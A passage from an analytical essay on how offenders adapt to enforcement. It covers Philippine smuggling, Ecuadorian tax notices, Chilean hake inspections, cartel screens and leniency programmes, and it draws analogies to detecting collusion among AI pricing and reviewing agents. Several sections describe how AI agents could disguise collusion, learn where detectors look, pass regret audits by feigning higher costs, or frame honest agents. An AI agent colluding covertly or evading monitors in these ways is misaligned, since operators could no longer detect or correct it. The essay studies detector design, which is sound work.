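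Yang explains the switch with a model in which each method has a fixed cost, such as setting up a front company in a zone, and a running cost that rises with the square of the share smuggled. If an importer owes duty D and smuggles a share s of its goods, its profit from smuggling is

Ds − γs² − K

where γ sets the running cost and K is the fixed cost. The most profitable share is D/2γ. In the example below, splitting shipments has no fixed cost, and the crackdown doubles its γ from 100 to 200. Using a zone has a γ of 62.5 and a fixed cost of 20.

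| Duty owed (D) | Splitting shipments, before | Splitting shipments, after | Using a zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Smuggles 50%, profit 25 | Smuggles 25%, profit 12.5 | Smuggles 80%, profit 20 |
| 60 | Smuggles 30%, profit 9 | Smuggles 15%, profit 4.5 | Smuggles 48%, loss 5.6 |

After the crackdown, the small importer halves its smuggling, and the duty it evades falls from 18 to 9. The large one pays to enter the zone and then smuggles more than before, so the duty it evades rises from 50 to 80. Total evaded duty rises from 68 to 89. The data fit this pattern. The shift towards the zones was larger for goods with high tariffs and high import volumes, where importers had more to gain from paying the fixed cost.

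Agents that collude openly may hold back to avoid attention, for example by fixing only a few prices. If a crackdown pushes them to develop a reliable disguise, they may then fix many more. This is a harder case for the deterrence view than the choice model allowed, because in that model a disguised scheme always brought in less than an open one.

### Offsetting the part that the authority can check

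Tax evaders don't need a new method if they can offset an honest figure on one line of the return with a false one on another. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied what happened when Ecuador's tax authority began to compare firms' reported revenue with information from their customers, banks and credit card companies. In 2011 and 2012 it emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that had reported too little revenue, asking them to correct returns for earlier years. Because those years were over, firms could change only what they reported.

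Between 11% and 19% of firms amended their returns, depending on the round. In two of the three rounds, the notice gave the authority's revenue figure, and firms that raised their reported revenue did so by 93 cents for every dollar of the gap between that figure and their original report. In the other round, the notice said only that a gap existed, and firms admitted to 36 cents per dollar, apparently less than they had been hiding.

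Across all three rounds, firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. They most often added to "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority could not check without a full audit. The average amending firm reported about $86,000 more revenue and $80,000 more costs, and owed $1,851 more tax. The notices brought in about $2 million. If the amending firms had matched the authority's figures and changed nothing else, the total would have been around $23 million.

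Some of the added costs were probably genuine. Carrillo and colleagues found that 26% of all returns understated costs, whether or not they also understated revenue, perhaps because small firms attract fewer audits. But forgetfulness probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. More than a quarter of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue at all, and so many firms are unlikely to have forgotten revenue and costs of nearly equal size.

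A detector based on reported revenue would have appeared very successful. Similarly, if an operator screened only list prices, a pricing agent could lower them to a competitive level and recover the money through smaller discounts or higher delivery charges.

### How fish sellers learned about inspections

The closest field evidence on concealment comes from Chile, which bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) ran a randomised trial during the 2015 ban with 106 groups of market sellers, each rotating between several street markets. Inspectors visited 83 groups. A seller caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

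The researchers measured sales independently of the inspectors by sending mystery shoppers who asked for hake even when none was on display. In markets with inspections alone, the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake fell by 17.8 percentage points relative to the control group. The share selling hake in any form fell by 13.0 points, which was not statistically significant. Some sellers had moved their fish to a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban, an excuse that inspectors often accepted. Many of these sellers told the shoppers that the fish was fresh.

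These tricks were clearly a response to enforcement. In markets more than 10 km from any inspected group, the shoppers found no hidden or "frozen" hake after inspections began. In the inspected groups, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake at the end of the month hid or froze it, and after a fourth visit almost all of them did. In the selection table, too, most of the remaining offences are covert, even though the total may have fallen. The cause in the hake markets was partly different, because many sellers were learning new methods.

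In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, a seller learns from each inspection how often inspectors come, which discourages sales, and where they don't look, which makes sales safer. The trial therefore varied both the timing and the frequency of visits.

| Inspection schedule | Change in stalls selling any hake (percentage points) | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −6.0 | $13.11 |
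| Unpredictable | −19.2 | $4.51 |
| Twice a week | −7.0 | $17.79 |
| Once a week | −16.2 | $4.13 |

The difference between predictable and unpredictable visits was statistically significant. Sellers on a predictable schedule appear to have moved their sales to the markets and days that inspectors skipped, although this comparison was not randomised. The difference between one and two visits a week could have been due to chance. In the model's simulations, frequent visits reduce sales faster at first, then do worse for a while because sellers learn the loopholes sooner. They do better again once sellers have little left to learn, but a month-long trial would miss that stage.

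It could also miss later adaptation. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a scheme in India to monitor nurses' absences that worked well at first but had no effect after 18 months because health officials had undermined it.

### What supporters of the deterrence view can reply

Researchers did not show that total misconduct rose in any of these cases. Yang's estimate for the Philippines is compatible with a small fall. In Chile, unpredictable inspections reduced hake sales even when hidden and frozen fish were counted, and they seem to have affected fishermen too. Fishermen from villages that supplied at least one inspected group were 24 percentage points more likely than others to say they had earned less that September than a year earlier. There was also no sign that hake sales had moved to the control markets.

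Authorities can adapt too, as Ecuador did when it later targeted the false costs firms had used to offset their added revenue. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) examines "ghost firms", which sell fake receipts that their clients use to claim deductions. Pursuing these firms had achieved little, because they could close and reopen under new names. From 2016, the authority instead wrote to more than 1,500 of their clients and required them to remove the deductions. Many did not respond, but reported income tax still rose by $20.6 million within three months. Firms that responded owed over $44,000 more on average.

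The two rounds of notices are not directly comparable, since the authority chose the later recipients mainly for their large false deductions. Still, they suggest that once the authority has identified a second method of evasion, that method may be easier to counter than the first. However, purchases from ghost firms in the same data clustered just below $5,000, the amount above which firms had to pay through a bank and leave a record.

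Unpredictable inspection is the most practical part of the reply, but it mainly stopped sellers from choosing safe days and markets. It did not make coolers any easier to search, and it works only if there are enough inspections. Suppose a seller gains 50 from a day's illegal sales, risks a fine of 200 and has no way to hide the fish. The seller will stop only if the chance of a visit exceeds 25%. An inspector with a 30% chance of visiting to divide between two markets would deter nobody by giving each 15%, but would stop the sales at one market by giving it the full 30%. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model leads to the same conclusion for the long run. Random spot checks on AI agents could fail for this reason if they were too rare.

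Another option is to make the offence less profitable. In some areas, the Chilean authorities used letters, flyers and posters to ask shoppers not to buy hake in September. Where they did this without inspections, the share of stalls selling hake fell by 13.1 percentage points, about as much as under inspections alone, though this estimate was also imprecise. None of these sellers hid or froze their fish, since they had no inspections to evade. Measures that help buyers turn down inflated prices might likewise reduce collusion among pricing agents without giving them a reason to disguise it.

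### What the cases have in common

In all three countries, enforcement covered one method and left a good substitute almost untouched: duty-free zones in the Philippines, unverified costs in Ecuador, and coolers, ice and markets that inspectors did not visit in Chile. Offenders could also find out what had changed, because the Philippine government announced its new limits, the Ecuadorian notices showed which line of the return was wrong, and Chilean sellers watched the inspectors at work. Enforcement did not reduce what offenders stood to gain. Importers still wanted to save duty, firms wanted to pay less tax, and sellers had customers asking for hake.

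An operator who reads agents' messages but ignores their prices recreates the first of these conditions. The second depends on how much agents can learn about the detector, which an operator can partly control. Selection can favour covert collusion even if agents learn nothing about the detector. The third condition holds for any agent whose instructions reward profit however it is earned.

The comparison with collusion is less certain because most of these offenders could switch methods without much help, whereas colluding agents have to switch together. Yang still expects organised groups to be especially prone to switching, because they can more easily afford the fixed cost of a new method. Many copies of one model could similarly share the work of developing one, so even a small gain from collusion for each copy would make the disguise worthwhile.

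## The view that the outcome depends on how the detector is built

In Chile, inspections appeared to cut hake sales more when sellers couldn't predict them, so the design of enforcement can matter as well as its strength. The third view is that the detector's design decides the outcome. On this view, a well-built detector leaves colluders with fewer profitable options however they adapt, while a badly built one can help them collude. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this for screens that look for rigged bids, assuming bidders know the screen and plan around it.

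### Bidding under a known test

In the model, a public buyer needs a supplier for a new project in every round, and the same firms compete each time. They submit sealed bids, which may not exceed a published maximum called the reserve price. The lowest bidder wins and receives the amount it bid. The buyer then publishes all the bids, so cartel members can see whether everyone kept to their agreement.

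On a set date, a regulator tests the bids from the most recent rounds. A firm that fails faces an investigation and an expected fine. The firms know the date and the test from the start, although the main results also hold if the date is random.

Firms value later profits less than current ones, and the discount factor measures how much less. At a discount factor of 0.4, earning 100 in the next round is worth 40 now, and earning 100 in the round after that is worth 16.

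### A test that strengthens a cartel

Ortner and colleagues begin with a test that backfires. It flags any lasting jump in the winning bid. Such jumps are a common warning sign because prices may jump when a cartel forms or breaks up.

Suppose two firms have no costs and the reserve price is 100. If both always bid 100, each wins half the contracts at random and expects to earn 50 per round. At a discount factor of 0.4, those earnings are worth 50 / (1 − 0.4), or about 83. A firm that bids 99.99 wins this round's contract for certain. The other firm then starts a price war that wipes out all later profit, but the first firm has already earned almost 100, which is more than 83. Agreeing on a lower price doesn't help, because it shrinks both sums in proportion. Without a regulator, the cartel fails and both firms bid 0. Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain the agreed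 price.

Now suppose the regulator announces that it will fine both firms after the fourth round if the winning bid has jumped by more than 20. The firms agree to bid 100 three times and 80 in the fourth round, and to bid 0 from then on if either breaks the agreement. If both comply, the price never jumps by more than 20 and they avoid the fine. If one undercuts in an early round, the price drops to 0 and both are fined. Neither firm can prevent the drop by raising its own bid, since the lowest bid sets the price.

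| Round | Value of keeping to the agreement | Value of undercutting, before the fine | Fine needed to deter undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6 | 100 | 304 |
| 2 | 76.4 | 100 | 148 |
| 3 | 66 | 100 | 85 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

The fine has to be largest in round 1 because the firm would pay it three rounds later, when it counts for only 6.4% as much. The firms also have to drop to 80 as planned. If they bid 100 in the fourth round, one of them could undercut slightly without causing a jump of more than 20, but any undercut from 80 would exceed that limit.

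A fine above 304 therefore keeps the cartel together in every round. The buyer pays 380 for four contracts that would have cost it nothing without the test. The firms keep colluding and hide it no better than before. The fine supplies a punishment that they could not impose on each other, and raising it further only makes the cartel more secure.

Ortner and colleagues credit Cyrenne (1999) and Harrington (2004) with the earlier warning. Both modelled cartels that risked investigation when prices moved sharply, and found that this risk could raise profits because members could use the threat of investigation to discipline one another. McCutcheon (1997) found that oversight can also help cartels by discouraging firms from renegotiating after one of them cheats, which makes the threat of a price war more believable.

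### Why a cartel can't use a safe test as a threat

A firm can fail the jump test because of what its rival does. Once a price war starts, even a firm that returns to honest bidding pays the fine. Ortner and colleagues propose safe tests to prevent this.

They call a firm competitive if, in every round, it does the best for itself in that round given how the others bid. The others may be colluding. A test is asymptotically safe if every firm that bids competitively during the tested rounds satisfies

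Pr(the firm passes) ≥ 1 − G(M), where G(M) → 0 as M grows

Here M is the number of tested rounds and G(M) is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. The condition must hold in every market the regulator considers possible, regardless of the firms' costs, what they know about each other and how the other firms behave. The condition means that a firm that acts competitively passes almost surely once there is enough data.

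A firm that leaves a cartel can then protect itself by bidding competitively while the regulator is watching. Its former partners can still start a price war, but they can't get it fined. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a fine of 304 adds only about 0.3 to the expected cost of leaving. In the *Online Appendix* to a later version of the paper, Ortner, Chassang and Kawai (2025) restate the argument by saying that a safe test barely changes the worst payoff a firm's competitors can force on it.

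### What safe tests guarantee

The main result follows from this protection. If the regulator tests many rounds and the test is far enough in the future, any arrangement that firms can sustain under a safe test is close to one they could have sustained without a regulator. Competitive firms lose almost nothing under a safe test, so it gives firms no meaningful new reason to form a cartel.

Cartels may survive, but any that do will have adapted their bids to pass the test. If the fine is 100 times the most a firm could earn from all later auctions, then in equilibrium the firm's chance of failing is at most 1% plus the false-alarm rate, because a firm that expected a higher chance would do better to compete. The regulator should see hardly any alarms whether the cartels have dissolved or adapted. Like the operator who counts alarms, it can't tell from the count which has happened.

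The result also limits which arrangements are possible, but it does not determine which one a cartel chooses. In the smuggling example based on Yang's model, a crackdown pushed the large importer into a duty-free zone that was already available, where it evaded more duty for less profit. A safe test could likewise push colluders from one workable scheme to another that earns them less and does more harm. This is less likely in an auction, because most of what the cartel gains there comes directly from the buyer.

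### The close-bids test

Safe tests can also reduce collusion. Firms that know one another's costs often collude best by bidding almost the same high price, so Ortner and colleagues examine a test that counts how often a firm loses by a narrow margin.

A competitive firm should rarely lose by a small margin if preparing a bid costs money. Ortner and colleagues cite estimates that preparing a bid for a California highway contract costs 2.2% to 3.9% of the project's expected cost. Suppose a bid costs 4 to prepare and the reserve price is 100. To expect to recover that 4, a firm must earn at least 4 before bid costs when it wins. Lowering its bid by 1 would give up at most a quarter of that profit. If the firm were losing by less than 1 in more than a quarter of auctions, the extra wins would be worth more than the lost profit, so a competitive firm would already have lowered its bid.

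The general limit on narrow losses is Δ/κ, where Δ is the margin that counts as narrow and κ is the cost of a bid. The regulator sets its threshold above this limit to allow for chance. In the example, the limit is 25%. With a threshold of 40%, the paper's formula guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 32% after 100 auctions and at most 1.1% after 400. The true rate may be much lower, but guaranteeing a low rate requires data from many auctions.

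Ortner and colleagues then show that the test can make collusion collapse. They consider two firms with identical costs, and a buyer who cancels the auction unless both bid. Without a test, firms that are patient enough both bid 100 in every round. To pass the test, they have to lower the winning bid in some of the tested rounds. The cost of preparing bids stays the same, so their profit falls by a larger percentage than the price does, and they have less to lose by undercutting. If they were only just patient enough to sustain a price of 100, they can't sustain a lower one. Because they expect less profit in the tested rounds, they also have less reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

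This proves that a safe test can break up a cartel, but the effect in the example above is tiny. The proof guarantees a collapse there only for discount factors from 0.52083 to 0.52088. Firms that are much more patient could pass the test with an average winning bid of about 99.8, which saves the buyer 0.2%. A different safe test might achieve more, but the paper's firmest result is that safe tests do no harm.

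Safe tests can also be combined. If a regulator flags any firm that fails either of two safe tests, the combined test is still safe, because the two small false-alarm rates add up to a small rate. The regulator can therefore keep adding safe tests to block more ways of adapting. It can also flag a firm only if it fails both a safe test and an unsafe one, for instance by looking first for unusually high prices and applying the safe test only to the suspicious cases. This combination is also safe, but it catches fewer cartels than the safe test alone.

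### The missing bids in Tsuchiura

A cartel can avoid a close-bids test by keeping its bids apart. Ortner and colleagues looked for signs of this in about 400 auctions held by the Japanese city of Tsuchiura between May 2007 and October 2009. The median auction had five bidders, and the median winning bid was about $98,000. Chassang and Ortner had already found evidence of collusion there.

Honest firms sometimes win or lose by very little. In Tsuchiura, bids were almost never very close together, and few winning bids came close to the reserve price. Competition authorities often use variance screens, which flag auctions with unusually close bids. A cartel trying to avoid such a screen would leave this kind of gap between its bids.

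The gap is itself suspicious. Suppose a firm won 100 auctions and would still have won all 100 if it had bid 1% more each time. It could have earned more at no risk, so it was not maximizing its profit. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a missing-bids test. Roughly, a firm fails if it would have lost less than 1% of its wins by raising all its bids by 1%. The test is safe without any assumption about the firms' costs or information, and the Tsuchiura bids fail it.

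A cartel that faces both tests has to submit enough close bids to look competitive, but not so many that they look like copies. It must sometimes let the winner's margin shrink to almost nothing, which requires more careful coordination.

The Tsuchiura data are less certain evidence of adaptation. Ortner and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and mention a rival explanation from work by Kawai and colleagues, that the same pattern can arise when a mediator helps a cartel coordinate its bids. Such a cartel might leave a gap without thinking about regulators. Ortner and colleagues also do not compare bids before and after a screen came into use. They give Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as examples of countries whose authorities use screens, but not Japan.

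Some other findings support the view that missing bids are a sign of collusion. Chassang and colleagues found the same pattern in auctions run by Japan's infrastructure ministry and by municipalities in the Tohoku region. Missing bids were more common when winning bids were high. In industries investigated for bid-rigging, they were also more common before the investigation than after it. An experiment that sent letters to Japanese firms gives more direct evidence of how suspected bid-riggers react.

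### Which existing screens are safe

Ortner and colleagues also check whether screens that economists already use are safe.

| What the screen looks for | Is it safe? |
|---|---|
| Sudden jumps in price | No. An honest firm bidding against a cartel in a price war shows the same jumps. |
| Similar firms that bid differently | No. An honest firm and a cartel member bid differently even when their costs are alike. |
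| Bids that move together for no visible reason | Yes, if the firms' costs are otherwise unrelated. |
| Firms that take turns winning | Not in its simple form. A version that compares only narrow winners with narrow losers is safe. |
| Losing bids that don't follow costs | Probably not, but a cartel can't use it as a threat. |

Detectors that compare similar firms are especially open to abuse. If one cartel member bids more on large projects and another bids less on them, a third firm can't match both, so the two can make it fail the comparison whatever it does.

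The screen for losing bids is an example of a test that is harmless but not safe. A firm with a colluding rival may have good reasons to ignore its own costs when it bids, so it might fail the test even when it is acting competitively. But it can always pass by basing its bids on its costs, even if this earns it a little less, so its rivals can't force a fine on it.

Variance screens are unlikely to be safe because they usually analyze one auction at a time. The close-bids and missing-bids tests check for similar patterns but track each firm over many auctions.

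### What an honest AI agent would never do

Building a safe test for AI agents requires identifying conduct that an honest agent would almost never show, whatever the other agents do. For pricing agents, economists have a candidate called regret, which is the extra profit a seller could have made by charging a different price whenever it charged a particular one. In Lee and Park's two-seller market, a seller at the competitive price has no regret, while a seller charging the joint price of 1.92 has a regret of at least 0.07 per potential customer in each round, because it could have undercut its rival.

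Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, suggest placing each pricing algorithm inside a "wrapper", a program that can override its prices. The wrapper follows the algorithm's recommendation when this raises current profit and picks other prices when the recommendations leave too much regret. As regret approaches zero, sellers lose the ability to keep prices high through later rewards and punishments. Nobody has to understand the algorithm, which would be an advantage with a large language model. They leave open how long this would take and in which markets it would work.

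*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes an audit that estimates a seller's regret from its own records. An algorithm that doesn't collude may still fail if it hasn't recorded enough data, so sellers might have to modify their algorithms to make them auditable. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) shows that the choice of regret measure matters. A weaker measure compares a seller's results only with those of the best single price in hindsight. If an algorithm meets only this standard, a rival can manipulate it into charging more than the competitive price.

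The same paper finds that a seller can pass the test by pretending to have higher costs. Under Lee and Park's demand curve, a seller that claimed a unit cost of about 1.53 instead of 1 would appear to have no regret at a price of 1.92. An operator that knows its agent's costs could detect this, but a competition authority might not.

Honest sellers can also fail for reasons the benchmark leaves out. Chassang and Ortner point out that a firm may hold mistaken beliefs about its rivals or make errors. It may also price low to gain experience, or high because it has too much work. Language models also make pricing errors, and a regret audit alone could not show whether a model like Mistral 7B in Lee and Park's test had colluded or priced badly.

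The close-bids test may also work less well for AI agents, because they can prepare bids cheaply. If a bid costs 0.1 instead of 4, the regulator must count only losses by less than 0.025 to keep the limit at 25%. A cartel could avoid such losses by spacing its bids slightly further apart. The missing-bids test does not depend on the cost of bidding, so it should carry over to AI bidders more easily.

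Detectors outside markets often have no equivalent benchmark. Honest agents that review code can approve the same faulty change, especially if they are copies of one model, so agreement doesn't prove collusion. An operator that treats agreement as proof will penalise honest agents, and may also give colluders a way to threaten members who want to leave. Suppose a detector flags any sudden change in how an agent votes. An agent has to change its votes to leave a colluding group, so the detector makes staying safer. If the operator shuts down the whole group after an alarm, each member also has a reason to stop the others from leaving. Such threats matter only to agents that take the penalty into account.

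Detectors that read messages or internal states can have the same flaw. If an operator penalises everyone in an email thread about price-fixing, a colluder can get an honest agent penalised by writing to it. A safer detector would respond only to what an agent itself sends or does. Mohsin and Rahman tested a published type of probe under which an agent could not clear itself by refusing to collude.

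An operator can sometimes do without the missing benchmark by banning something honest agents have no need to do, such as sending private messages to other bidders. Any such message is then a violation, whatever it contains, and if the operator can verify the sender, a rival cannot fake a violation in another agent's name. Agents can still collude tacitly without breaking the rule, so the operator would also need to test their prices or decisions.

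## How cartels reorganised after leniency programmes arrived

Human cartels have already had to adapt to leniency programmes, which work well against agreements but poorly against other forms of coordination. These programmes waive or reduce the penalty for a cartel member that reports the cartel. The United States adopted one in the 1970s, but it had little effect until 1993, when the Department of Justice made the promise of amnesty clearer and broader. Dozens of countries then copied it. Economists have since studied how cartels responded, and whether the arrangements that replaced the old agreements cost buyers as much.

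### Why a possible informer weakens a cartel

*The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion* (Emons, 2020) models two firms that fix prices together. Either can undercut the other and take the whole profit for one period, after which the cartel ends and both earn nothing. Convicted firms pay a fine, except for the first to confess, which pays nothing. If both confess at once, each has an even chance of being treated as first.

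Suppose each firm earns 100 per period from collusion and the fine is 200. The authority opens an investigation in 20% of periods and, without a confession, wins half of those investigations, so the expected fine is 20 per period. The patience firms need to keep the cartel going depends on when the authority accepts confessions.

| When a firm can confess and avoid the fine | Lowest discount factor that sustains the cartel |
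|---|---|
| Never | 0.56 |
| Only before an investigation opens | 0.60 |
| Before or after an investigation opens | 0.71 |

Without leniency, a firm that undercuts earns 200 but still faces the expected fine of 20. A leniency programme lets it confess in the same period and keep the full 200. The incentive to confess is strongest once an investigation has opened, because a firm that stays silent then has a 50% chance of paying the fine. Even a firm that would prefer to stay silent may confess if it thinks its partner is about to.

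A detector that reads messages can miss an agreement in coded language, but a cartel member who informs knows the code. In the earlier choice model, leniency therefore raises the chance of catching covert agreements as well as open ones. It helps much less against tacit collusion, because firms that never made an agreement have none to report. In *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism*, Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2019) quote the US judge Richard Posner as writing that it is "difficult to prove illegal collusion without witnesses to an agreement". They expect some firms to move from explicit agreements to tacit coordination before resorting to competition.

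Leniency also has little effect on very patient firms. In the example, a cartel with a discount factor of 0.9 survives under all three rules. Emons also finds that a cartel can exploit the programme if the firms agree in advance that, when an investigation opens, both will confess, stop colluding while it lasts, and then start again. If investigations occur in 2% of periods, each firm loses an average of 2 in profit and 2 in fines per period, and keeps 96 of its 100.

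Planning to confess also removes a reason to limit collusion. Firms that intend to stay silent may fix prices in only some markets, because a smaller cartel is harder to convict. Limiting the cartel doesn't help firms that intend to confess, since they will be convicted anyway, so they collude in every market.

### What cartel discoveries can and can't show

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested a model of cartel behaviour on every US cartel case over 20 years. Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the OECD, reports that discoveries jumped immediately after the 1993 leniency reform, then quickly fell back to their earlier level. The jump remained when Miller allowed for the business cycle, the size of fines and the authority's budget. Miller's results were consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence.

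Miller interprets the jump as better detection and the later fall as deterrence. But discoveries would also fall if the surviving cartels had learned to prevent confessions. Suppose 100 cartels exist, the authority discovers 10% of them each year, and ten new ones form to replace those discovered. A leniency programme raises the discovery rate to 15%, so the authority finds 15 cartels in the first year. The table shows two ways the following years might go.

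| What happens after the first year | Cartels at the start of year 2 | Discovery rate in year 2 | Discoveries in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 more cartels give up | 67 | 15% | 10 |
| None give up, but the rest learn to prevent confessions | 95 | 10% | 9.5 |

The authority would see almost the same figures in both cases. Lapenta makes the related objection that Miller's method draws conclusions about hidden cartels from discovered ones, and so assumes the two are alike.

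Leniency can also weaken other enforcement. In *Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program* (Harrington and Chang, 2012), the authority has limited staff, so cases that begin with a confession take time away from the rest. If those cases need as much work as any other and penalties are low, the programme can increase the number of cartels. In the example based on Emons's model, halving the frequency of investigations would lower the required discount factor under the second rule from 0.60 to 0.55, slightly below its level without leniency.

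In Harrington and Chang's model, leniency shortens the lives of unstable cartels or stops them from forming, because their main risk is that a member will confess. The main risk to stable cartels is an ordinary investigation, so they may last longer if the authority has less time for such investigations. Leniency may therefore leave behind the cartels that are hardest to break up, even if it reduces the total number.

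Harrington and Chang also warn against judging a programme by its number of applicants. It could deter so many cartels that nobody applies, or attract many applicants while the number of cartels grows, so recent figures are hard to interpret. Lapenta reports that leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. They then recovered, and OECD (2025) figures show 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016. *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends* reports a further 20% fall in 2024. Its annual growth rates, which exclude the United States, imply that applications in 2024 were still about 37% below their 2015 level.

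Lapenta doubts that the long decline means there are fewer cartels, because studies in the EU and the US suggest that the share of undetected cartels is high and has been fairly stable for decades. The decline may have other causes. Authorities that rely on confessions may have neglected other investigations, leaving firms with less to fear from staying silent. Customers can sue a firm for damages even after the authority has waived its fine, which may deter firms from confessing. Cartels may also have become better at keeping their members from defecting.

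Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers can observe every cartel. According to Harrington and Chang, most such experiments find that leniency reduces the number of cartels, but in some, the cartels that still form charge higher prices. Lapenta describes an experiment by Bodnar and colleagues (2021) in which groups of three sellers could agree on prices and then confess. When customers could claim damages, fewer sellers confessed and cartels became more stable, though the fall in confessions was not statistically significant. These pricing games leave out some options that real firms have, such as merging.

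### Lower margins and more mergers

Dong, Massa and Žaldokas (2019), in *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers*, looked for the effects of leniency in company accounts, which reflect undiscovered cartels as well as discovered ones. Their data cover 54,189 firms in 63 countries and territories from 1990 to 2012. Because countries passed leniency laws at different times, the researchers could compare firms in countries that had just passed one with firms in countries that had not yet passed one.

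After a leniency law, gross margins fell by 14.8% of their previous average. A firm that had kept 30% of its revenue after paying the direct costs of its products would keep about 25.6%. The annual value of mergers rose from 0.6% to 1.3% of firms' total assets. Dong and colleagues found consistent results when they matched each firm with a similar one abroad, and when they looked at laws in the countries a firm's industry exported to.

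The fall in margins is surprisingly large for an average across all firms. If only one firm in ten had belonged to a cartel and the law affected nobody else, those firms would have had to lose more than their entire margin. Either collusion was very common, or the laws also reduced the margins of firms outside cartels, which could happen if a cartel's high prices had allowed those firms to charge more too. Something else may also have reduced margins at about the same time, although the comparison with export markets makes a purely domestic cause less likely.

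Dong and colleagues argue that mergers partly replaced the cartels. Profitability fell less at firms that merged after a leniency law than at similar firms that didn't merge, including those that had tried and failed. Share prices also fell at the merging firms' likely customers. Those customers would have had less reason to expect losses if the mergers had mainly cut costs.

However, a merger that replaces a cartel should be between competitors, and the effect is much smaller when Dong and colleagues count only those mergers, as Heim, Hüschelrath and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Anticompetitive Effect of Minority Share Acquisitions*. Some of the other deals may have been a response to lower profits. The share prices also reflect what investors expected, which may differ from what customers later paid.

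Research on known cartel members supports the idea of substitution more directly. Heim and colleagues cite two such studies. Marx and Zhou (2015) examined 135 mergers and joint ventures among members of convicted European cartels, and found that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme appeared to speed up these deals. Davies and colleagues (2015) found that mergers became more frequent after cartels broke down. Both studies leave out undiscovered cartels, whose members had less reason to merge.

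A merger is easier to see than a secret agreement, and authorities can block it. But Heim and colleagues cite evidence that US authorities hardly ever investigate mergers too small to require notification. A merged firm can raise prices without an agreement and no longer has a partner that might undercut or report it. Two sellers could achieve something similar by handing their pricing to a single AI agent, which would leave no messages for a detector to read.

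Enforcement also reduced some forms of cooperation that it did not target. Heim and colleagues report Sovinsky's (2021) finding that US firms became significantly less likely to join research joint ventures after the 1993 reform. These ventures give competitors a legitimate reason to meet and exchange information, which is useful to a cartel. If firms had been joining partly to collude, leniency made membership less valuable. This resembles the diffusion of benefits that criminologists have found around crime hot spots.

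### Buying shares in a rival

A firm can also buy a minority stake in a competitor. Heim and colleagues studied these purchases in 63 countries, 54 of which introduced leniency programmes between 1990 and 2013. Purchases of minority stakes in domestic competitors rose sharply within a year or two of a programme's introduction and then returned to normal. Purchases of stakes in foreign firms or non-competitors did not increase, so a general boom in share buying probably does not explain the rise.

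The increase occurred only where the programme posed a serious threat, meaning that antitrust enforcement was effective, corruption was low, and price-fixing was a crime. The increase was also limited to stakes of 10% to 25% in large firms. Stakes of this size matter to the buyer but do not normally trigger a merger review.

A stake in a rival can help a cartel by making betrayal more expensive. In the earlier example, suppose firm A owns 20% of firm B. If A confesses and B has to pay a fine of 200, A loses 40 through its shares. If A undercuts B and takes B's profit of 100, it loses another 20. B therefore has less reason to fear that A will confess, and so less reason to confess first.

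Cartels used this method long before leniency existed. In the 1920s, the American firm du Pont and the British firm Nobel led an international explosives cartel, and the German firm DAG was making inroads into their markets. Both bought shares in DAG. Nobel's chairman wrote that the investment secured "a closer and more binding community of interests" than any other form of cooperation, and reported that DAG had agreed to stay out of British markets for five years. In 2014, Brazil's competition authority fined six cement companies for running a cartel. It found that they had used minority stakes to share information and weaken competition, and ordered them to sell the stakes.

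Buying a minority stake in a competitor can also raise prices without any agreement, because the buyer earns part of the competitor's profits. Heim and colleagues therefore can't tell how many of the purchases kept a cartel together and how many weakened competition after one had collapsed. They cite Nain and Wang (2018), who found that 774 minority purchases in US manufacturing between 1980 and 2010 raised prices by 2% on average. Most of those purchases probably had nothing to do with leniency. A stake that kept a cartel together could cost customers as much as the original agreement, since the agreement would still be in force.

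US authorities can review purchases of minority shareholdings, but they challenge fewer than 1% of them. Cartel members seem to have moved towards conduct that authorities rarely challenged, much like the Ecuadorian firms that added costs the tax authority could not easily check. Unlike those costs, share purchases leave records, so an authority that wanted to investigate them would know where to start.

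### Coordinating in public

Firms that no longer dare to meet in private can still tell their competitors a great deal in public. In a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission, the head of the truck-rental company U-Haul used a conference call with financial analysts to suggest that its rival Budget follow it in raising prices. Bourveau and colleagues tested whether US firms in general revealed more after cartel enforcement became tougher.

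They used leniency laws in other countries, because many cartels are international and a confession abroad can expose the American members too. Each industry's exposure to these laws depended on its imports in 1990. An industry with imports from Canada equal to 10% of its sales and imports from Japan equal to 30% would have seen its exposure rise to 0.1 when Canada passed a leniency law in 1999 and to 0.4 when Japan followed in 2005.

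Listed US companies must publish important sales contracts but can ask the securities regulator to keep details such as prices confidential. Bourveau and colleagues found that firms made fewer such requests as their exposure to leniency laws increased. After Canada's law, three US pharmaceutical companies stopped hiding details of their sales contracts, and two makers of storage devices did the same after Japan's. In the industries most exposed to each law, the law explained on average 19% of the variation in a firm's requests over time. This result rests on only 414 yearly observations of firms that filed sales contracts.

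In a second test, Bourveau and colleagues counted how often executives at 1,605 firms used words such as "product", "customer" and "client" in their opening statements on conference calls. The share of these words rose with exposure. For the most exposed industries, each law explained about 5% of the variation within a firm. Word counts are a crude measure of coordination, because executives facing tougher competition might also talk more about their products and customers.

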